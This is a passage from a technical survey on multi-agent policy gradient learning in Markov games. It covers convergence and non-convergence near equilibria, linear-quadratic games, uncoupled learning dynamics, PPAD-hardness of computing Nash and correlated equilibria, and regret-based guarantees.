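in at most 2D/(ηΔ) steps, rounded up. The step size can be as large as the players like, because a longer step in the right direction only projects back to the same corner.

The coordination game, with its rewards halved to fit between 0 and 1, shows how small this neighbourhood is. In the ten-state version, each state is a copy of the same game, the players' actions do not affect transitions, and the players spend equal time in every state.

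| States | γ | Largest probability of B covered by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0078 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.000078 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.00000078 |

In the one-state game, with small steps, the players reach the better equilibrium whenever their probabilities of choosing A add up to more than 2/3. This region covers 78% of joint policies. The discount factor only rescales the gradients here, so it doesn't change the region. The theorem proves that a neighbourhood exists in every game with a strict equilibrium, but its formula gives little information about the neighbourhood's true size.

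### Linear-quadratic games that repel

Linear-quadratic games, a standard model in control theory, have continuous states and actions. The state is a vector z that evolves as

z_{t+1} = A z_t + Σ_i B_i u_{i,t},

where u_{i,t} = −K_i z_t is player i's action and the matrix K_i is its policy. Player i minimises the sum over time of zᵀQ_i z + u_iᵀR_i u_i. In this model a best response is usually unique, so the argument about indifference does not apply and an equilibrium could attract.

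In linear-quadratic games too, every stationary point is a Nash equilibrium if the starting states cover every direction. This is because, with the other players fixed, player i faces a single-player control problem, the linear-quadratic regulator, whose only stationary point under that condition is the optimum. But *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) showed that gradient play can still avoid the equilibrium.

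The condition concerns the Jacobian of the players' cost gradients at the equilibrium. Since the players now descend these gradients, they approach the equilibrium along directions whose eigenvalues have positive real parts and move away along those whose eigenvalues have negative real parts. Each player's own cost curves upwards at its best response, so the eigenvalues have a positive sum and at least one direction attracts. If another eigenvalue has a negative real part, and none has a real part of zero, the equilibrium is a saddle. For small steps, the update is smooth and invertible near the saddle, and only starting points on a lower-dimensional surface converge to it. That surface has zero volume, as does any set of starting points that the update later carries onto it. Players that start at random in a small ball around the equilibrium therefore do not converge to it, with probability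 1.

Mazumdar and colleagues looked for such games by random search. Each game had two players, a two-dimensional state and one-dimensional actions, which makes four policy parameters in all. They drew the entries of A uniformly between 0 and 1 and fixed the rest:

B_1 = (1, 1), B_2 = (b, 1), Q_1 = diag(0.01, 1), Q_2 = diag(1, q), R_1 = 0.01, R_2 = r.

For each setting of b, q and r, they drew 1,000 matrices A, computed an equilibrium and checked its eigenvalues. The share of games with a saddle ranged from 0% to 25% across settings and peaked near r = 0.35, b = 0 and q = 0.01. With b = 0, the share was at least 5% at every value of q and r they tried. With q = 0.01 and r = 0.1, they found no saddles as they varied b between −0.5 and 0.5. These last two results are hard to reconcile near b = 0, where the settings overlap. The frequencies therefore show that such games are easy to find, but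 are not a reliable estimate of how common they are.

In two of these games, players using gradient play with a step size of 0.05 started within 0.25 of the equilibrium but moved away from it. In each game, they settled into the same limit cycle from different starts, and their time-averaged policies did not match the equilibrium either. One game had eigenvalues 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. In its most repelling direction, with eigenvalue −0.21, the distance from the equilibrium grows by about 1% per update, so a displacement of 0.001 takes about 530 updates to reach 0.25. Smaller steps would slow this growth but not reverse it.

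If the equilibrium is unique, the players avoid the only stationary point. Mazumdar and colleagues treat the equilibrium as unique in the sampled games, but Hambly, Xu and Yang (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods Find the Nash Equilibrium...*, point out that uniqueness is unclear in this infinite-horizon setting. The observed cycles are failures to converge whether or not the equilibrium is unique. Zero-sum linear-quadratic games have no saddles of this kind, so gradient play always converges locally in them.

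### When learning does converge in these games

Hambly and colleagues study games with a fixed number of rounds T, in which players can use a different policy matrix in each round and random noise disturbs the state. They assume a unique equilibrium. Each player uses natural policy gradient, which multiplies the player's gradient by the inverse of the state's covariance matrix.

The proof tracks how much each player's policy would cost it above the equilibrium cost if all the others were at equilibrium. The sum of these excess costs shrinks by a constant factor at every update if

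σ⁵/‖Σ*‖ > 20(N−1)² T² d · b⁴ · (C_max + ψ)⁴ / (σ_Q² σ_R²) · (a factor that can grow geometrically with T).

N is the number of players, d the dimension of the state, and b the largest norm of any B_i. σ is the smallest variance of the starting state or the noise in any direction, and Σ* is the total state covariance at equilibrium. C_max is the largest equilibrium cost, and ψ measures how far the players start from equilibrium. σ_Q and σ_R are the smallest singular values of the cost matrices.

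This condition is better understood as a limit on drift than as a requirement for enough noise. Hambly and colleagues read it the second way and say that noise helps players escape traps. But the exact update they write out depends only on the dynamics, the cost matrices and the current policies, so changing the noise changes the costs that measure the policies' error, but not the policies themselves. The right side of the condition contains (N−1)² and b⁴, so it vanishes for a single player and is small when players have little influence on the shared state. If each player's influence shrinks like 1/N, the right side falls like 1/N². Hambly and colleagues also prove a similar theorem for ordinary gradient steps, under a different condition.

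They also reran the first of the two cycling games with T = 10. From starts within 0.3 of the equilibrium, natural policy gradient came within 0.5% of the equilibrium costs in about 1,000 updates, even without noise. It diverged when the start was up to 0.42 away and both players used a step size of 0.001. Raising player 2's step size to 0.01 or starting closer restored convergence. These results do not contradict the earlier one, because the finite game has 40 policy parameters instead of four and the method is different.

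Noise does affect convergence when players estimate their gradients. In another two-player game, sampled natural gradient diverged at noise variances up to 0.001, but at a variance of 0.1 it came within 5% of the equilibrium costs in 300 updates.

In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (August 2026), Chu, Gao and Zhang proved convergence for players who do not know that they have opponents. Each player sees only the shared state and its own actions. It fits a single-player linear model to its recent data, computes the best policy for that model, and uses that policy with some added noise for the next, longer period. The model omits the opponents, but because they also use linear policies, the fitted coefficients reflect their influence. Each player therefore computes an approximate best response to the others' recent policies.

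The theorem covers best-response steps rather than gradient steps, and it makes the strong assumption that, from anywhere in the set of allowed policies, switching all players to their best responses reduces their distance from equilibrium to at most c < 1 times its previous value. This makes the equilibrium unique and globally attracting for exact best responses, so the proof only has to show that learning from data preserves the attraction. The theorem also requires the state to stay bounded under all allowed policies.

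If each period is twice as long as the last and exploration shrinks at the usual single-player rate, the error after t steps falls like t^(−1/4) when c is below about 0.84. When c = 0.95, it falls only like t^(−0.074), so halving the error takes about 12,000 times as many steps, rather than 16 times as many. Chu and colleagues found persistent oscillations in a game whose only equilibrium was unstable. When there were several stable equilibria, the players sometimes reached one and sometimes oscillated.

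### Which equilibrium the players reach

When several equilibria attract, the starting policies determine which one the players reach, and a better equilibrium need not attract more of them. In the coordination game, 78% of joint policies lead to the equilibrium with a payoff of 2. If a player that chooses A alone loses 4 instead of getting nothing, the mixed equilibrium moves from 1/3 to 5/7, and only 16% of joint policies lead to the better equilibrium. Gradient play converges in both versions because both are potential games, but in the second it usually converges to the worse equilibrium.

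Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, try to influence which equilibrium learning reaches. They choose a target set of equilibria, such as those with the highest payoffs, and measure the probability that learning enters its basin, the region from which the local theorem guarantees convergence. Their players use Meta-MAPG, an existing method that adds two corrections to the gradient. One accounts for how a player's current policy affects its own later updates, and the other for how it affects the other players' updates. The second correction requires a model of how the others learn, so the players are no longer independent.

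The method was tested on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and on a stag hunt, in which players do best if they all cooperate but a player who cooperates alone does badly. The table shows how many of 100 runs ended in cooperation.

| Update | Stag hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% | 8% |
| With own-learning correction only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer-learning correction only | 42% | 32% |
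| With both | 42% | 37% |

In the stag hunt, the peer-learning correction raised the share of starting policies that led to cooperation from 27.0% to 42.6%, on a grid of 441. Ordinary gradient play with steps of matching size stayed at about 27%, so the whole gain comes from the correction and not from longer steps.

The correction generally does not vanish at an equilibrium, so leaving it on moves the point where learning stops. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore phase it out once the players have entered the basin of attraction, after which ordinary gradient play can converge. In the stag hunt, cooperation was about as frequent with this schedule (42.5% of 80 runs) as with a constant correction (41.25% of 80 runs).

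By their theorem, the correction enlarges the guaranteed region if it points towards the target equilibrium when near it. In the stag hunt, they found that the first correction mostly pointed towards cooperation, but they did not measure the quantity in the theorem. The experiments also adjust unrestricted scores instead of probabilities, which places full cooperation at infinite scores, while the theorem concerns a finite point. The evidence with neural networks is weak. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, the median return was zero under every method, and a single run produced most of the apparent advantage of the peer-learning correction.

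### Why local theorems do not add up to a global one

A global convergence theorem would follow if the basins of attraction of the strict equilibria covered almost all joint policies. The two-state game has no strict equilibrium, so it does not meet this condition.

A game can also have a strict equilibrium that gradient play never reaches from many starting policies. Suppose we add a third action, C, to matching pennies. If both players choose C, each gets 2. If only one does, that player loses 2 and the other gets nothing. Both choosing C is a strict equilibrium, so it attracts nearby policies. But when each player chooses C with probability below 1/3, C is the worst action for both. Gradient play then reduces its probability to zero, leaving ordinary matching pennies. Unless the players land exactly on the mixed equilibrium of that game, they spiral outwards until the Nash gap is at least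 0.5, and it stays at or above that level.

Noise does not reliably fix this. It may carry players into a good basin, but Giannou and colleagues point out that it can also carry them out. They conclude that convergence from every start requires strong global structure, such as a potential function or opposed interests. General games lack this structure, they note, even with a single state. Impossibility results for uncoupled dynamics, in which no player's update uses the others' rewards, also support this conclusion.

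## Why no general guarantee of reaching Nash can be expected

The convergence theorems so far assume a potential function, opposed interests or a start close to a strict equilibrium. There are two obstacles to a theorem without such conditions, lack of information and computing time. First, a player that doesn't know the others' rewards can't tell where its own equilibrium policy lies, so every smooth learning rule without memory fails in some games, however long it runs. Second, complexity theorists believe that finding an approximate equilibrium takes more than polynomial time in the worst case, even when all the rewards are known.

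### Uncoupled dynamics

A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's update may depend on that player's own rewards and observations of play, but not on the other players' rewards. Independent policy gradient is uncoupled because player i's gradient depends on the others' policies but not on their rewards. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced the term in 2003 and proved that no smooth uncoupled rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game that has only one.

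Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, restate the theorem for rules of the form

dx_i/dt = F_i(x; u_i),

where x contains all the players' strategies, u_i is player i's own payoff function and F_i is continuously differentiable. To succeed on a family of games with unique equilibria, the rule must have each game's equilibrium as a rest point that attracts every trajectory, and all eigenvalues of the Jacobian there must have negative real parts. The theorem states that on some families no uncoupled rule succeeds.

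One such family has three players in a circle, each with two actions. Each player wants to choose differently from the next player. Player i earns w_i if it plays its first action while the next player plays its second, 1 if it plays its second while the next player plays its first, and nothing if they match. The weights w_i are all close to 1. Three players in a circle can't all differ from their neighbours, so there is no deterministic equilibrium. If x_i is the probability of player i's first action, player i is indifferent only when

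x_{i+1} = w_i / (1 + w_i).

In the unique equilibrium, all three players are indifferent.

Player 2's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on w_1, which appears only in player 1's payoff. When all the weights are 1, each player plays each action half the time at equilibrium. If w_1 rises to 1.1, player 2's equilibrium probability becomes 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524, while players 1 and 3 stay at one half. Player 2's payoff function does not change, so an uncoupled rule must use the same F_2 in both games, and F_2 must be zero at both (½, ½, ½) and (½, 0.524, ½). The same holds for every w_1 near 1, so F_2 is zero along an interval of player 2's strategies, and its derivative with respect to x_2 is zero at the original game's equilibrium.

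The same is true of the other two players, so all three diagonal entries of the Jacobian are zero. Its eigenvalues therefore sum to zero, which means they can't all have negative real parts.

The Jacobian of gradient play has a zero diagonal at every fully mixed equilibrium because players there are indifferent. In Hart and Mas-Colell's argument, the zeros follow from uncoupledness instead, so the argument also covers smooth rules that don't follow gradients, and it extends to discrete updates. If the players move from x to G(x), each derivative of G_i with respect to x_i must equal 1 at the equilibrium, so the three eigenvalues of G's Jacobian sum to 3. They therefore can't all be below 1 in absolute value, as they would have to be for the distance to the equilibrium to shrink geometrically, whatever the step size.

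For gradient play with all weights equal to 1, writing d_i for x_i − ½, the update is

d_i ← d_i − ηd_{i+1}.

The players approach the equilibrium only if all three start with the same probability. Otherwise, the squared distance from the line of equal probabilities grows by a factor of 1 + η + η² per update, or 11% when η = 0.1, until a player's probability reaches 0 or 1. The growth in matching pennies was 4η², which disappears in the limit of infinitely small steps, but here it includes a term linear in η, so the players spiral outwards even in continuous time.

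### Memory and random search

The theorem covers deterministic, smooth, time-independent rules whose only state is the current strategies. The eigenvalue condition also matters, because without it a rule might still converge, but more slowly than exponentially. The proof also requires that a player cannot infer the other players' payoffs from its own. In a zero-sum game a player's own payoffs determine its opponent's, and players with identical rewards share one payoff function. Requiring rules to be uncoupled therefore removes no payoff information in these classes, which is consistent with the positive results for them.

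Players with some memory and randomness can search for an equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed that an uncoupled rule that reacts only to the last round can't guarantee convergence to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one, but a rule that uses the last two rounds can. In one such rule, a player repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and its action was a best response, and otherwise picks an action at random. Once all players have played the same pure equilibrium twice in a row, no player changes its action again.

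The search can be very slow. With ten players, two actions each and a single pure equilibrium, a random draw hits the equilibrium once in 1,024 rounds on average. It must do so twice in a row, which takes about a million rounds. In a Markov game, the players would have to search over deterministic policies. Two players with two actions in each of ten states have 2^20 joint deterministic policies, so the same search would take about a trillion rounds. Hart and Mansour measured this difficulty by the amount of information that uncoupled players must exchange, and showed that it can grow exponentially with the number of players.

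Other procedures bring play close to a mixed equilibrium. In regret testing, a player keeps one strategy for a long period while occasionally trying alternatives, and draws a new strategy at random if an alternative does clearly better. According to Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong's survey, such procedures can succeed even when players never see their opponents' actions. But Babichenko proved that when players know so little, every rule fails to reach a pure equilibrium in a non-negligible share of the games that have one, although approximate equilibria can still be reached.

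Learning dynamics can still fail to reach a Nash equilibrium when players know each other's rewards. Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove used topology to construct games in which every continuous dynamic, coupled or not, fails to reach a Nash equilibrium from some starting points.

### Higher-order dynamics

A deterministic uncoupled rule can also escape the theorem if each player keeps extra variables, such as a running average of past payoffs. Control theorists call such rules higher-order. Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, describe one kind, anticipatory learning. If p_i lists the current payoffs of player i's actions, the player keeps a lagged copy z_i that follows

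dz_i/dt = λ(p_i − z_i)

and learns as if its payoffs were p_i + kλ(p_i − z_i). When λ is large, λ(p_i − z_i) is close to the rate at which the payoffs are changing, so the player responds to a forecast, as in optimistic gradient methods.

In the three-player game, anticipation reverses the outward spiral. With k = 1 and large λ, three of the eigenvalues have real parts close to −½ and the rest have much more negative real parts, so the equilibrium is attracting. The players still don't respond directly to their own displacement, but each lagged variable decays at rate λ. This decay adds negative entries to the diagonal of the enlarged Jacobian, so its eigenvalues no longer have to sum to zero.

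Toonsi and Shamma prove that this works much more generally. They consider finite matrix games with a fully mixed equilibrium that satisfies a regularity condition, which also makes the equilibrium isolated. For each such game, some higher-order uncoupled version of replicator dynamics, a smooth relative of gradient play, converges to that equilibrium exponentially fast from nearby strategies. The same dynamics still work after small changes to the payoffs. Toonsi and Shamma prove similar results for a form of gradient play and for players who see only the payoffs they receive.

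The guarantee is local, and the rule's parameters depend on the game. Each player learns using only its own payoffs, but whoever sets the parameters must account for every player's payoffs. No single choice of parameters works for every game. Toonsi and Shamma construct pairs of games such that any higher-order rule that is locally stable at the mixed equilibrium of one game is unstable at the mixed equilibrium of the other.

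Some mixed equilibria also require extra variables that are unstable on their own. This conflicts with a natural requirement on a learning rule, that a player whose payoffs stop changing should end up playing a best response. The anticipatory rule has a related limit in the coordination game, where one eigenvalue at the mixed equilibrium remains positive for all values of k and λ. This matters little there, because the players can reach a strict equilibrium instead. All these theorems concern matrix games, so they don't cover players whose policies also change how often play visits each state.

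### From small gradients to a hard computation

The second obstacle, which would remain even if every player knew all the rewards, involves PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. The standard example is End of the Line. Two small circuits describe a directed graph with exponentially many vertices by computing each vertex's successor and predecessor. Each vertex has at most one incoming edge and one outgoing edge, and one given vertex is the start of a path. That path must end somewhere, and the task is to find its end or an endpoint of any other path. Following the path always works but can take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

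Computing a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game is PPAD-complete, meaning that the problem is in PPAD and is at least as hard as every other problem there. A general theorem about gradients would therefore have a surprising consequence. Suppose that in every Markov game, independent policy gradient found a joint policy at which every player's predicted gain is at most ε, within a number of updates polynomial in the size of the game, the horizon 1/(1−γ), the mismatch coefficient C and 1/ε. The following steps would then solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time:

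1. Take any two-player matrix game with A actions per player and rewards between 0 and 1, and treat it as a Markov game with one state and γ = 0.
2. With one state, the visitation distribution never changes, so C = 1. Each player's value is linear in its own strategy, so its predicted gain equals its gap.
3. Set ε = 1/A and simulate both players. Each update takes two matrix-vector products and two projections, and the numbers involved get longer by only a polynomial amount over the run.
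4. Compute both gaps after each update and stop when neither exceeds 1/A.

Under the assumed guarantee, simulating the algorithm would find a 1/A-Nash equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that this problem is PPAD-hard, so every problem in PPAD could then be solved in polynomial time. A best-iterate guarantee would have the same consequence, because the simulation can check every joint policy it produces. A guarantee for sampled gradients would imply that every problem in PPAD can be solved in randomised polynomial time.

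The difficulty of the problem depends on the required accuracy. For a fixed error such as 0.01, an algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an approximate equilibrium of a two-player matrix game in time A^{O(log A)}, which is slightly more than polynomial. The reduction therefore needs an error that shrinks as the game grows. Rubinstein proved that for games with many players and two actions each, the problem is PPAD-hard even for some constant error.

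The problem remains even if the running time can grow with the mismatch coefficient C, because C = 1 in the hard games. The coefficient matters when there are many states, where guaranteeing a gap of at most ε requires predicted gains of at most ε/C. If play is equally likely to start in any of S states, C is at most S/(1−γ), so ε/C is smaller than ε by only a polynomial factor. But if some state has an exponentially small starting probability, C can be exponentially large, and the bound on the gradients achievable in polynomial time may not give a useful bound on the gap.

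PPAD-hardness still allows a method to reach equilibrium after exponentially many updates, but it restricts how one could prove such convergence. If every update improved some easily computed function by a noticeable amount until the Nash gap was small, finding an equilibrium would be a local search problem. All of PPAD would then lie in PLS, the class of such problems, whose searches may take exponentially long. Complexity theorists don't expect PLS to contain PPAD. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, give the same reason why their attempts to find correlated equilibria through contraction arguments were too optimistic.

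Hardness does not rule out fast convergence in typical games. The hard games encode circuits in their payoffs, and a random or practical game may have no such structure. This would be consistent with the fast convergence that Sun and colleagues observed in random games with little regularisation. Hardness also does not determine whether a method converges in the limit. Plain gradient play has no general guarantee of doing so, because it fails to converge in matching pennies and in the three-player game.

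### Markov perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete

Markov games include matrix games as a special case, so finding their equilibria is at least as hard. Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* that finding an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing only their own policy, whatever the starting state, is PPAD-complete. The problem is therefore not much harder than it is for matrix games, even though a player with A actions in each of S states has A^S deterministic policies.

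Their proof adapts the map that Nash used for matrix games. Let g_i(s, a_i) be the gain in player i's value from state s if it always took action a_i in that state and changed nothing else, or zero if the value would fall. The map changes player i's probability of a_i to

[π_i(a_i | s) + g_i(s, a_i)] / [1 + Σ_b g_i(s, b)].

When both players in the two-state game send half the time, always keeping would raise player 1's value from state 1 by 0.5, and always sending would lower it. The map therefore raises player 1's probability of keeping from 0.5 to (0.5 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 0.67.

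The fixed points of the map are exactly the Markov perfect equilibria. To place the problem in PPAD, Deng and colleagues show that the map is Lipschitz with constant 9nS²A²r_max/(1−γ)², where r_max bounds the rewards. Because this constant is polynomial in the number of states, a joint policy that the map moves only slightly is an approximate equilibrium, and finding one reduces to End of the Line. Membership in PPAD also makes the problem very unlikely to be NP-hard, since NP-hardness would then imply that NP equals co-NP.

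### Stationary correlated equilibria are hard too

Letting players correlate their actions does not remove the hardness in Markov games if the correlated policy has to be stationary. A linear program finds a coarse correlated equilibrium of a matrix game in polynomial time, but *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding a stationary one in a Markov game is PPAD-hard, even with two players, a constant discount factor and a constant error relative to the range of values.

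Their games are turn-based, meaning only one player's action matters in each state. The two-state game of keeping and sending is also turn-based. Correlation has no effect in such games, because the other player's simultaneous action can't change the reward or the next state. These games therefore have equilibrium collapse, and the hardness of Nash carries over. This also strengthens the earlier reduction, which needed a shrinking error for two players.

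Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang distinguish two versions of the equilibrium. In a perfect equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating from any state. They prove, without further assumptions, that this version is hard to compute. The weaker version limits only the average gain over the starting distribution, so a player may still gain a lot by deviating in a small share of the states. Their proof that this version is hard to compute to within a constant error assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture.

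In July 2026, Farina and colleagues extended both results to two-player games in which one player controls every transition but both affect the rewards. Anagnostides and colleagues' fast method for such games also requires equilibrium collapse. Without it, finding even a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete. This hardness holds with two actions per player and any fixed discount factor in [1/16, 1).

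The proof encodes a circuit in the game. Each variable has its own state, where one player controls the transitions and the other earns 1 for matching the controller's action. The other player therefore copies the controller whenever the controller is nearly deterministic. The controller's incentives come mainly from the states its actions lead to, and the transitions make it choose the value that the next gate requires. The players' actions may remain strongly correlated, so the proof doesn't depend on turning a correlated equilibrium into a Nash equilibrium.

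This hardness arises only if both players affect the rewards. If only the player who doesn't control the transitions affected the rewards, the players could first solve each state's matrix game, and the controller could then solve an ordinary MDP.

### The status of the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

The conjecture concerns generalised circuits, in which every node has a value between 0 and 1 and each gate imposes a condition on its output, such as copying a value, adding two values or comparing them. The circuits may contain cycles, but some assignment always satisfies every gate approximately. Finding one is PPAD-hard. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured in 2016 that the problem stays hard when a small constant fraction of the gates may fail. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) gives a precise version, in which the tolerance of each gate and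 the allowed fraction of failures are both constants. An equilibrium with a small average gap corresponds to an assignment in which a small fraction of the gates may fail, because the incentives may fail in some states.

OpenAI proved the conjecture in September 2026 in a preprint entitled *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture*, which is cited in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026). The proof uses a quasilinear reduction, whose output is only slightly larger than its input. Farina and colleagues assume the conjecture for Pure-Circuit, a simpler kind of circuit problem, but *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) had already proved the two versions equivalent. The constant-error theorems for average gains therefore no longer rest on an open conjecture. Some newer papers still state their results conditionally, including *Exploring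 the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), which concerns markets where buyers have equal budgets.

The problem is only known to be hard when the allowed fraction of failures is small. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit fractions above which some versions of the circuit problem can be solved in polynomial time. The equilibrium theorems likewise prove hardness only below some constant error, so they don't rule out fast algorithms for rough approximations.

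Rubinstein's evidence that two-player matrix games need more than polynomial time at a constant error rests on another assumption that has lost support, that End of the Line takes nearly exponential time. This is the PPAD counterpart of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the satisfiability of logical formulas. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved the original hypothesis false in October 2026. This does not by itself refute the PPAD version, but it makes that version less plausible, because a satisfiability solver can also search for the end of a line. The PPAD-hardness results do not depend on either hypothesis.

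## Weaker targets: regret and correlated equilibrium

In matrix games, the history of independent learners' play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium even when their strategies never converge. Such an equilibrium is much harder to reach in Markov games, where plain gradient steps lead to something weaker.

### Regret in matrix games

Player i's regret after T episodes is the most it could have gained over the whole run by using one fixed policy throughout:

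Reg_i(T) = max over π_i′ of Σ_t [V_i(π_i′, π_-i,t) − V_i(π_t)].

Nash regret allows a different best response in every episode, so a player's average regret can never exceed it.

Suppose a mediator draws one episode t at random and the players then play π_t. If player i instead commits to π_i′ before the draw, its expected gain is its regret against π_i′ divided by T. The mixture of past joint policies is therefore an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player's regret exceeds εT. This follows from the definitions alone, so it also holds in Markov games, where the difficulty is keeping regret low.

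The regret bound used earlier for zero-sum matrix games holds whatever the other players do, so it also covers matrix games with general rewards and any number of players. If every player takes gradient steps with a step size proportional to 1/√T, each player's average regret shrinks like 1/√T. In the three-player game where each player wants to differ from the next, the strategies spiral away from the only Nash equilibrium, yet the history of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

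A coarse correlated equilibrium can be much worse than a Nash equilibrium. Ahunbay (2025), in *First-order (coarse) correlated equilibria in non-concave games*, points out that a first-price auction with complete information can have such equilibria with poor total welfare even though its only Nash equilibrium is efficient.

### Why states break the argument

Consider a game with H rounds per episode, in which a Markov policy may depend on the current state and the round, but not on earlier events. By the performance difference lemma, player i's total gain from a Markov deviation π_i′ is

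Σ_h Σ_s Σ_t d′_{t,h}(s) Σ_{a_i} π_i′(a_i | s) A_{i,t}(s, a_i),

where A_{i,t} is the advantage in episode t and d′_{t,h}(s) is the probability that play would have been in state s in round h if player i had used π_i′. In a one-round matrix game this weight is always 1. In a Markov game it depends on the deviation and on the other players' changing policies, and player i can't observe it, which is the same obstacle that the averaging argument met. A separate no-regret rule in each state keeps only the unweighted sums small.

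No efficient algorithm can keep regret low against arbitrary opponents in a Markov game. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) therefore asks whether an efficient algorithm can keep regret low when every player runs it.

The answer depends on which deviations are allowed. A player can gain from memory against a mixture of Markov policies, though not against a single one. In an example adapted from Foster and colleagues, a game has one state and two rounds. Player 1 earns ½ in the first round if player 2 plays action 1, and ½ in the second round if the two players' actions match. Player 2 always plays action 1 in half of the episodes and always plays action 2 in the other half. Every Markov policy earns player 1 an average of ½. Player 1 can earn an average of ¾ by using the first reward to infer player 2's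 action and matching it in the second round. Player 1's average regret is therefore at least ¼ if deviations may use memory, even when it is zero against Markov deviations.

### What the positive results give up

V-learning, which Jin, Liu, Wang and Yu introduced in 2021, finds an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium after a number of episodes proportional to 1/ε² and polynomial in H, the number of states and the largest number of actions any player has. The bound doesn't depend on the number of joint actions, which grows exponentially with the number of players. The players learn independently, but the equilibrium combines the policies they used during learning and isn't any single one of them. To play it, they draw a past episode k at random. In each state they reach, they draw one of the visits to that state up to episode k, set k to the episode of that visit, and use the action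 probabilities they had then. Each draw depends on the previous ones, so the policy isn't Markov. The players also need shared random bits, because they must all make the same draws.

Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang's algorithm, SPoCMAR, produces a simpler policy. The policy is Markov but may change from round to round, which avoids the hardness of computing stationary equilibria. It also correlates the players' actions within each state. A player who deviates gains nothing by using memory, because the others' behaviour depends only on the current state and round. However, Yorulmaz and colleagues note that the players need shared random bits both while learning and when playing the resulting policy.

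If players share randomness, they can easily achieve low regret by running V-learning for the first T^(2/3) episodes and playing its output for the rest, which keeps their regret at order T^(2/3). Foster and colleagues argue that assuming shared randomness is too strong because it removes the difference between computing an equilibrium and learning with low regret.

Erez and co-authors do without it by having all players run policy optimisation. Foster and colleagues report that the 2022 version of this work bounds regret by order T^(3/4), but only against Markov deviations and in a game the players already know. Yorulmaz and colleagues describe the 2025 version more narrowly, as achieving sublinear regret when players affect one another's losses but not one another's transitions. Under that restriction, the weights d′_{t,h}(s) depend only on π_i′, so they stay fixed during the run, which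 removes the main obstacle.

DORIS, by Zhan, Lee and Yang, lets the players affect transitions but requires each player to see the others' policies after every episode. Its regret grows with the square root of T times the logarithm of the number of allowed deviations. With two states, two actions and ten rounds, that logarithm is about 14 for deterministic Markov policies but more than 260,000 for deterministic policies with memory. DORIS also stores a weight for every deviation.

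### Low regret would produce a Nash equilibrium

If independent learners achieved low regret within T episodes, the mixture of their policies would be a coarse correlated equilibrium made of only T product policies (policies under which the players randomise separately). Foster and colleagues call such an equilibrium sparse and prove that finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player matrix game, even for a central algorithm that knows the whole Markov game.

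The proof turns any matrix game with payoffs between 0 and 1 into a Markov game. In each episode, the players play the matrix game N times with payoffs scaled by 1/N, and after each round both players see the actions taken, which are recorded in the state. If the mixture of the Markov product policies π_1, …, π_T is a coarse correlated equilibrium, then in some round of some π_t the players' action probabilities form an approximate Nash equilibrium of the matrix game. An algorithm can find it by checking all TN candidates.

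The proof shows that otherwise one of the players could profit by working out during the episode which policy the mediator drew:

1. Player 1 knows player 2's T possible policies but not which one is in use. It starts with equal weight on each. After every round, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to player 2's actual action.
2. Player 1 forecasts the next action with the weighted average of the T policies. The correct policy starts with weight 1/T, so the forecasts' total logarithmic loss exceeds that of the correct policy by at most log T. This implies that the expected error per round, measured in total variation distance, averages at most √(log T / N).
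3. In every round, player 1 plays a best response to its forecast. This costs it at most twice the forecast error compared with a best response to player 2's true strategy. Player 2 has the same kind of deviation.
4. If no round of any π_t is an ε-Nash equilibrium, at least one player could gain ε in every round. The gains from the two players' separate deviations then add up to at least ε − 4√(log T / N).

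If log T is below ε²N/64, the two gains add up to more than ε/2, so one player gains more than ε/4 and the mixture is not an ε/4-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. With ε = 0.1 and N = 100,000, the argument applies to every run of up to about six million episodes. The forecasting rule, Vovk's aggregating algorithm from online learning, relies on memory, so the theorem concerns regret against all deviations, including those with memory.

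Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee low regret in every two-player Markov game within polynomially many episodes, unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm. Here "low" means average regret that shrinks polynomially as the game grows. Independent policy gradient with exact gradients takes polynomial time per update and plays product policies of this kind, so the theorem applies to it. The theorem also applies to the learning phase of V-learning, but not to its final policy, because that policy isn't sparse. Foster and colleagues write the final policy as a mixture of up to K^(KHS+1) product policies, where K is the number of learning episodes and S is the number of states.

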